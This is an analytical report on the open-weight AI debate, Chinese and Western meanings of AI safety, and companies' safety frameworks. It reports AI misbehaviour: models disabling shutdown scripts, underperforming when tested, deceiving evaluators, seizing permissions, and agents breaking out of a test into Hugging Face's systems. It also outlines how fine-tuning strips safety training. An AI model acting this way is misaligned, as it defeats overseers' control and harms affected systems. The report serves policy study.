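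Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would not prevent this, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for an army. His second fear was misuse and misalignment, which open weights might make worse, but a ban on business use would be unlikely to stop terrorists. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

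Amodei and the signatories disagreed less than the quarrel around them suggested. Neither wanted a ban, and both wanted targeted rules against unlawfully copying closed models, although the signatories defended distillation in general as an ordinary technique. They disagreed mainly over the burden of proof. Amodei wanted developers to test for danger before release, while the signatories did not ask for compulsory tests. The signatories also assumed that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thought this assumption was at least as likely to be wrong as right.

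By mid-October, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models but was restricting them in narrower ways, such as through government procurement, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

### The case for spreading it

Mark Zuckerberg made the most ambitious argument for wide access, first in a Wall Street Journal column on 28 July and then at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a memo dated 10 August. He treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a single owner of superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if such skill were widespread, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses.

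Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to loss of control. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however well its makers aligned it, because people's values conflict. He would rather have many AI agents with different owners and goals, so that they keep one another in check. He considers a developer most dangerous if it trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. METR needed Anthropic's permission to review the company's risk report, whereas researchers can examine K3 without anyone's permission. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) mostly discusses dangers, but it credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art system. Open weights also help defenders. Zuckerberg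 points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

The argument for spreading powerful AI is strongest where a defence can spread as fast as an attack. A software patch can reach millions of machines in days, but a vaccine cannot reach millions of people that quickly. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even with a crash programme like the American one for COVID-19 vaccines. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control the physical materials, and would change his approach if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for such cases would be reasonable with fraud, but the first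 case involving a virus could be a catastrophic pandemic, and by then nobody could withdraw the released weights.

Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than the lawyer example implies, because a large model needs expensive computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, says this expense confines misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-resourced groups. It must also limit who benefits. But the barrier is falling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers.

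A harder problem, which Zuckerberg himself identifies, is that a self-improving AI system might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same computing power, and so outweigh everyone else's systems combined. He hopes that several laboratories reach this stage at about the same time, and that companies collectively devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. His balance of power therefore depends on restraint by competitors, even though he rejects a coordinated slowdown.

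### Why the same safeguard works differently

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its computers. It can screen the question, screen the answer, keep a record and close the customer's account. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model without the company, so most of these protections disappear:

| Safeguard | Model hosted by its developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
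| Filters on questions and answers | Check every request | The user can switch them off |
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep out known abusers | There is no account to close |
| Monitoring of use | Can reveal a pattern of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Training the model to refuse | Tricks can defeat it, but the developer can repair it | The user can train it away |
| Removing dangerous training data | Limits what the model knows | Still limits it, unless the user supplies the knowledge |
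| Withdrawal | Takes effect for every customer | Existing copies keep working |

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it remains when the weights are released, but fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can undo it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. Some researchers have tried to make trained models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that as few as ten unrelated examples can restore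 it, which suggests that the unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Ordinary users don't need to do this work themselves, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

An open-weight developer must therefore rely mainly on what it leaves out of the model. Before training, it can filter dangerous material out of the training text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. One filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

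Filtering training data works better for some dangers than for others. Researchers have used it to greatly reduce models' knowledge of biological threats, but it does much less to change simple tendencies such as toxic language, and one version failed when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. It may not suit hacking at all, because finding a weakness to repair takes the same skill as finding one to exploit. A user can also give a filtered model the missing documents to read, and anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model what its developer left out.

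*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that safety training can be removed from closed models too. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. But a company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the examples, ban the customer or close the service, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft by December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

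### What the companies publish

Meta has changed its practice more than any other large developer. It published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. Meta's safety report found that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the company's "high risk" level before safeguards. For the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out that level in either biology or cybersecurity before safeguards. In August Zuckerberg promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

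Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. The announcement describes "strong safeguards" and leaves the detailed results to a separate document. But safety training is the safeguard that fine-tuning removes most easily. The most important measure is therefore how dangerous the model becomes after a skilled person has tried to remove that training, and the announcement gives no figure for this.

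OpenAI has publicly supported both sides. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, while still selling access to stronger closed models. In July 2026 it warned Washington about open weights and then signed the letter defending them. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). His colleague Dean Ball wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

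Google also signed, and it likewise sells access to Gemini while giving away the weights of its smaller Gemma models. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Mistral has long published weights. Amazon was among the 235 signatories that Willison counted by early August, and its cloud service offers Muse Spark Open for download. Anthropic did not sign. It gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models, but not their weights, so that they can find and fix flaws.

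Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish weights for models that compete with the leading American ones, but Z.ai now releases its models in stages. It first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then sold access to it, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Chinese developers may not always be free to choose how to release their models. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

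### Is this a difference of belief or of business?

Most companies' positions fit what they sell. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which K3 undercuts on price. The Next Web reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found the companies that had not signed the letter "far more interesting" than those that had. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to give K3 away. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch, and publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own computers.

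In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that giving away Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give away a model, which would ruin a company with only a model to sell.

Amodei's rejection of a ban went somewhat against Anthropic's commercial interest, since a ban would have removed cheap rivals from its home market. However, the chip controls and distillation rules he prefers would also slow those rivals. He has argued for years that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but Anthropic has never had to give up revenue because of that view.

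Meta's record is harder to explain by belief alone. If Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is a laboratory keeping a powerful model for itself, Meta should have been reluctant to close Muse Spark. In August he explained the return to open releases by saying the company's new AI laboratory was now "up and running", which is not a safety reason. Muse Spark Open also comes with a licence that limits commercial use. But the April safety tests gave Meta a reason for caution, so commercial interest need not be the whole explanation.

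OpenAI, Google and xAI reveal even less about their motives, because keeping the best model and giving away a weaker one is both the more cautious policy and the more profitable one. Signing the letter committed them to little, since it opposed only a ban and premature restrictions. Business interests probably explain what each company publishes better than beliefs about risk do. Amodei and Zuckerberg both accept that AI could help terrorists and that people could lose control of it, so the leaders' beliefs show more clearly in which danger they put first.

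### Could both camps accept a rule based on added risk?

Many researchers would judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk to society if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

If people can already get the same dangerous help cheaply elsewhere, publishing another model adds little risk. If the model would give them new dangerous help, the developer should wait to publish it. This rule should appeal to both camps, because Amodei says tests, not assumptions, should settle whether open models are riskier, and the July signatories objected to presuming that closed models are safer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

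Tse and colleagues show how a developer could apply such a rule by sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full if even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues also set the danger level lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer must plan for the worst that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. Z.ai's part in writing this matters because its business depends on open models and the rule could stop it from publishing one.

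Tse's group and Bengio's both point out a weakness in the rule, which is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose a regulator allowed any release that raised the risk of a major attack by no more than 10% above its level at the time. Ten releases in a row could each add 10% and pass, and the risk would end up about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as high as it began. A limit on the total increase since a fixed date would prevent this.

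Developers would also argue about what is "already available". Suppose a closed model can explain how to make a pathogen, but its developer's filters block almost everyone who asks. Releasing an open model with the same capability would make that information much easier for a terrorist to get, even though it would not advance what AI can do. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and somewhat lighter ones for models that match it. The lighter checks would be too lenient if the closed models were safe only because of their filters, so open models should be compared with what a malicious person can already obtain.

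Even with the right comparison, the least cautious developer would set the standard for everybody else. Once one company has published a dangerous model, its rivals can truthfully say that a similar release adds little risk. K3 may have made Muse Spark Open easier to justify in this way. The rule would mainly constrain the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability, so it would have to bind Chinese and American companies alike. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China's interest in preventing biological attacks might make limited cooperation possible.

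Zuckerberg would object more fundamentally, because a test of marginal risk normally counts the harm a release might do, while he worries most about the harm of withholding models. The test could include that harm, since a world without the release could be more dangerous if one company dominated it. But nobody knows how to measure that danger, and a developer could use it to excuse almost any release. Zuckerberg also says that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead, so he would probably resist a long test. But Meta already checks its models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before release, and he has promised that its independent directors will approve the criteria. Even without accepting Amodei's view of the danger, Meta could publish the results in a form that others could compare.

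Agreement seems most achievable if the rule treats each danger separately. Advocates of openness make their best case in cybersecurity, where defenders need strong models and can spread repairs quickly. Amodei's best case is in biology, where defence is slow and where filtering the training data has worked best. Developers could therefore publish models with considerable skill at finding software flaws but little knowledge of how to make pathogens. Medical researchers would lose some useful help from open models, but could get it from hosted models that check who is asking. The disagreement over loss of control would remain. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, so they omit it from their list of risks that open release increases, whereas Amodei wants every capable model tested for it.

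## Do Chinese and Western developers mean the same thing by AI safety?

A rule on open-weight models would have to bind Moonshot and Z.ai as well as Meta and OpenAI, so its terms would have to mean the same thing in Chinese and English. English-speaking engineers usually call protection from accidents "safety" and protection from deliberate attack "security". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Its official English translation is "cybersecurity" in the name of TC260, China's main standards body for AI, but "safety" in the title of TC260's main document on AI. Jeff Ding uses both words, separated by a slash, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

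What Chinese officials include under "safety" matters more than the fact that Chinese has one word for both safety and security. Sharing a word need not confuse anybody. German also has only one, *Sicherheit*, and English usage is unsettled too, since Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Communist Party's focus on "information content", or what a model tells people, as unwavering. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the 2025 version of TC260's document was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A safety team in San Francisco would recognise national security and long-term survival as aims, but would probably not expect social stability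 to be included.

Official talk of "controllable" AI is just as broad. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that the word can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi Jinping used a more specific term, "loss of control", in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. Arcesati is not sure that he meant what alignment researchers mean, because an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech had defined human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power.

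### What the state requires

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess any service that could sway public opinion and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A 2024 technical document from TC260 lists 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

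A company that fails the required assessment cannot launch its model, so it has a strong reason to spend on content controls first. The rules do not cover a model before its public release, although much of the risk from misalignment would arise while the model was running inside the company.

Loss of control comes up mainly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework is voluntary, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. Companies help to write the standards that follow.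 More than 200 organisations attended a May 2026 meeting that discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, describes misalignment in terms that Anthropic or OpenAI could have used. Its list of faults inherent in AI models includes taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. It gives examples of models that disabled their shutdown script and models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test and into real systems to raise their scores, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. TC260 classes this as a fault in the models, which is closer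 to OpenAI's and Anthropic's eventual diagnosis than to Meta's account of a badly configured test.

Binding Chinese rules have mostly dealt with harms the public can see. In 2026 the government banned virtual partners for minors, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, created no duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

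### Is obeying the government a safety strategy?

The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and its reviewers thought the three companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. The reviewers described a plan for highly advanced AI that leaves everything to government guidance as "complete passivity." *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as compliance.

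Compliance has an advantage, because a Chinese developer cannot drop the registration rules the way a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. The institute's reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

But a company that only complies with the rules will be only as careful as they require, and the binding Chinese rules cover forbidden content much more extensively than models that deceive their testers. Officials may also be unable to judge what companies show them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority over AI critically lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models.

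TC260 also intends companies to act without waiting for instructions. Under Framework 3.0, a company should assess itself first, a third party should check the result, and regulators should then re-examine a sample, as an official explains in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC admits that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' guardrails. Even if a developer relies on the state to find dangerous abilities, the process therefore starts with the developer's own tests.

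Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which a state-backed institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), gathered from the industry. Organisers reissued these in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by late 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

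### What four Chinese developers publish

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai has said and done the most about catastrophic risk. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, although the company's official communications do not discuss them.

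Z.ai's conduct in 2026 partly matched these statements. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The company claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Z.ai presented the release as a gain for defenders. Z.ai was selling access to the model while it held back the weights, so it gave up less than a company that had to withdraw a product would have. Its largest omission is a policy of its own. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI explains how an open-weight developer could sort its models by danger, but it doesn't name who at Z.ai can stop a release.

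**Alibaba**'s leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public, though its engineers disclose more. The institute's reviewers praised the company for being more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dealing properly with an incident in which an AI agent had acted without permission. They also found that both the team that builds the Qwen models and Alibaba's security department do safety work. Even so, they gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities.

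**DeepSeek's** views are harder to determine because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public and the Chinese government has reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval. When one of its researchers, Chen Deli, spoke at a state-backed conference in late 2025, he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he feared the end of human work. The company is more open in its technical papers. In its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, it acknowledged that better reasoning could make a jailbroken model's dangerous plans more workable, and that further training could remove the protections from public weights. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their tasks, the behavior that OpenAI blamed for much of the Hugging Face attack. DeepSeek also received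 an F for risk assessment.

**Moonshot** is not in the institute's index, although its Kimi K3 alarmed Washington more than any other Chinese model of 2026. Moonshot's 2025 report on the earlier Kimi K2 compared how well K2 and its open competitors resisted harmful requests. That test doesn't measure what somebody could do with the weights after training the refusals away. Concordia AI reported in late October that Kimi was curbing cyber offence, so Moonshot may be starting to take the same precautions as Z.ai.

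### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The best evidence that Chinese institutions work on loss of control comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The lab's long accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), assessed current models against it.

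The laboratory analyses each danger by asking where a model is running, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. It then sets a red line for an intolerable outcome and a yellow line for early warning that a model could contribute to it. These lines sort models into green, yellow and red zones much like those that Z.ai and Concordia AI later used for open weights, except that a red result can halt a model's development as well as its release.

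The researchers tested 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None crossed a red line.

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line |
| Copying itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
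| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

Several of these tests address misalignment in the same sense that Western developers use the term. The test of uncontrolled AI research checked whether models appear to accept their developers' aims while secretly pursuing a different one. One test of scheming checked whether models underperform on purpose to avoid closer oversight. The seven dangers do not include forbidden political content, although the researchers name "societal stability" among the things frontier AI could threaten.

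The results are out of date. A year later, American models had broken into real companies' systems, and Z.ai was holding back its model's weights because of the model's hacking skills. Concordia AI, which does its own monitoring of frontier models, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

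The report also shows only what the laboratory tests for, not what DeepSeek or Alibaba tests for before releasing a model. The laboratory's influence on these companies is likely to grow through standards. Its director chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in 2026, with police and security bodies as vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The committee that will write the rules therefore includes people concerned with each meaning of *anquan*. CAICT, which assesses companies' models, has also extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks.

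Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers of this series include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners. Under the proposal, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people responsible for them. The participants spoke for themselves and could not bind a company or a government, but their agreement makes it hard to argue that concern about loss of control is purely Western.

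### How well does "China against the West" fit?

Half the Western companies in the institute's index have no safety strategy of their own, so having one is not a shared Western approach. Meta, xAI and Mistral failed the existential safety domain, as did all three Chinese companies. Mistral, which works under the European Union's AI law, scored below every Chinese company overall, and reviewers complained that its leaders play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, Meta a D-, and xAI and Mistral each an F. Zhang's public position on the danger of superintelligence is much closer to Dario Amodei's than Arthur Mensch's is.

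If a Chinese company publishes nothing in English about safety, that is only weak evidence that it does no safety work. Most of what a company tells the CAC when it registers a service is not public, and DeepSeek's staff cannot speak freely. The institute tried to allow for this by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation and by including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, on the panel. But Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its questionnaire, and it gathered its evidence before GLM-5.3's staged release. Still, some safety work surely goes unreported because it was never done. A company that had carefully tested its models for biological weapons risks would gain foreign customers' trust by publishing a summary, and Beijing would have little obvious reason to object.

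The timing of China's interest in frontier risks suggests that concern depends more on how capable a country's models are than on its culture. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's collection that Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and became more concerned as the models neared the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Beijing has diplomatic reasons to sound responsible, since it is recruiting countries to a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. But Western leaders also grew more alarmed when their own models began to misbehave, so Chinese developers may be going through the same change a few months later.

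### Which dangers do both sides recognise?

| Danger | In China | Among Western developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | In Framework 3.0, and Z.ai's reason for delaying weights | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all test for it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for it | A central concern for Amodei, and Meta tests for it |
| Models that deceive or escape | In Framework 3.0, but with no binding rule | Central for Anthropic and OpenAI, doubted by Mistral |
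| Forbidden political content | A condition of public launch | Not part of safety |
| Losing access to foreign chips | A safety risk in Framework 3.0 | Anthropic wants to restrict China's access |

The two sides are closest on misuse. Graylin and colleagues consider cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons more likely common ground than loss of control. Chinese officials and experts had raised these dangers before the alarms of 2026. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at the 2025 Shanghai conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

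Chinese and Western developers describe loss of control in similar words but may not give the danger the same weight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier report in which a state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. In September 2026 the CAC itself flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and Framework 3.0 followed within days. Its preface warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. But the framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority, which sets it apart from Amodei's call to slow down.

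Chinese and Western meanings of AI safety differ completely on politics. A Chinese regulator would consider a model unsafe if it discussed banned subjects freely, while most Western developers would call restricting such discussion censorship. The two sides disagree just as sharply about export controls. TC260 lists "individual countries" cutting off chips and software as a risk to AI safety, whereas Amodei regards keeping advanced chips out of China as one of the most important ways to make AI safe.

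## Which safeguards do developers share despite disagreeing about misalignment?

Misuse is also the danger that developers' written policies treat most alike. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, the South Korean internet company Naver and the American start-up Magic. The comparison covers only companies that had already chosen to write such a policy, and it does not include Mistral or the Chinese developers.

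METR looked for nine elements. One was a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards once a model reaches it. METR had made the same count in March 2025, so the two editions show how the policies changed in nine months:

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
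| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 12 |

Most of the additions came from companies whose initial policies covered less. xAI added conditions for stopping a release, NVIDIA added conditions for stopping development, and both added some form of oversight. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, so the count can rise even when companies weaken their commitments, as several did with their pledges to pause.

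### Which dangers do the frameworks cover?

METR also listed the dangers that each company plans for. The table below updates its December 2025 list with later changes at Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research by AI | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the 2026 policy |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No category of its own |
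| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Not in 2025, but Meta now tests for it |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as "advanced autonomy" |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as models that copy themselves |
| Naver | Yes | Not named | No | Yes |
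| Cohere | No | Only as malware | No | No |

Eleven of the twelve companies planned for the risk of biological or chemical weapons, and eleven planned for cyberattacks if Cohere's concern with malware counts. In December 2025, only Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver listed misalignment or loss of control. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which brings the number of companies to four.

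The gaps in developers' safeguards do not match their leaders' beliefs about misalignment. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders talk most about losing control of AI, were missing from the misalignment column in 2025, while xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade on existential safety, was in it. OpenAI had also narrowed the list of capabilities it tracks. METR's March edition shows that the list included "model autonomy", which covered models that copy themselves, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, tracks only biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of that version, points out that only a dangerous level of hacking skill would trigger safeguards against misalignment.

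A better explanation is that thresholds for misuse are much easier to write. A developer can describe what a person with certain training could do with the model's help, then test whether the model gives that help. Misalignment concerns what a model would do if it had the chance, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Anthropic cites this as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on misalignment. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were mostly open research directions rather than safeguards. A company that also thinks the danger is remote has little reason to take on such a hard problem.

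Half of the frameworks cover AI research done by AI, probably because it is an ability, which developers can at least try to measure. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If better methods and bigger computers normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

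These lists are still changing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was revising its framework in August because its model Astra was close to the "Critical" level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI now covers much of its misalignment work in other documents, such as its incident disclosure scheme, so comparing only the frameworks understates what the company does.

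### From threat to safeguard at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagree about how much to fear misalignment, but both take the danger of biological weapons seriously.

Anthropic and Meta both start from an imagined attacker with limited expertise. Anthropic's is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Meta's 2025 framework, which METR quotes, describes "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill who use a model to carry out complex laboratory work. Both companies also plan for more expert attackers. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that lacks only one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new agent at least as deadly as COVID-19. Meta's most serious scenario is a group with extensive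 resources that uses AI to speed up work on a new agent.

The companies then test how much a model would help. In an uplift trial, researchers give novices a task related to making a weapon and compare those who have the model with those who do not. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and also tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen. METR lists Meta among the organisations that have assessed biological risk. In one common method, biologists write long questions and researchers compare the model's answers with those of experts.

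Anthropic and Meta both set thresholds based on how much a model would help an attacker. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it would "significantly help" an attacker with an undergraduate degree. Meta rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical by how much it would help someone carry out one of its threat scenarios. In April 2026, Meta concluded that Muse Spark had probably reached the high level before safeguards were applied.

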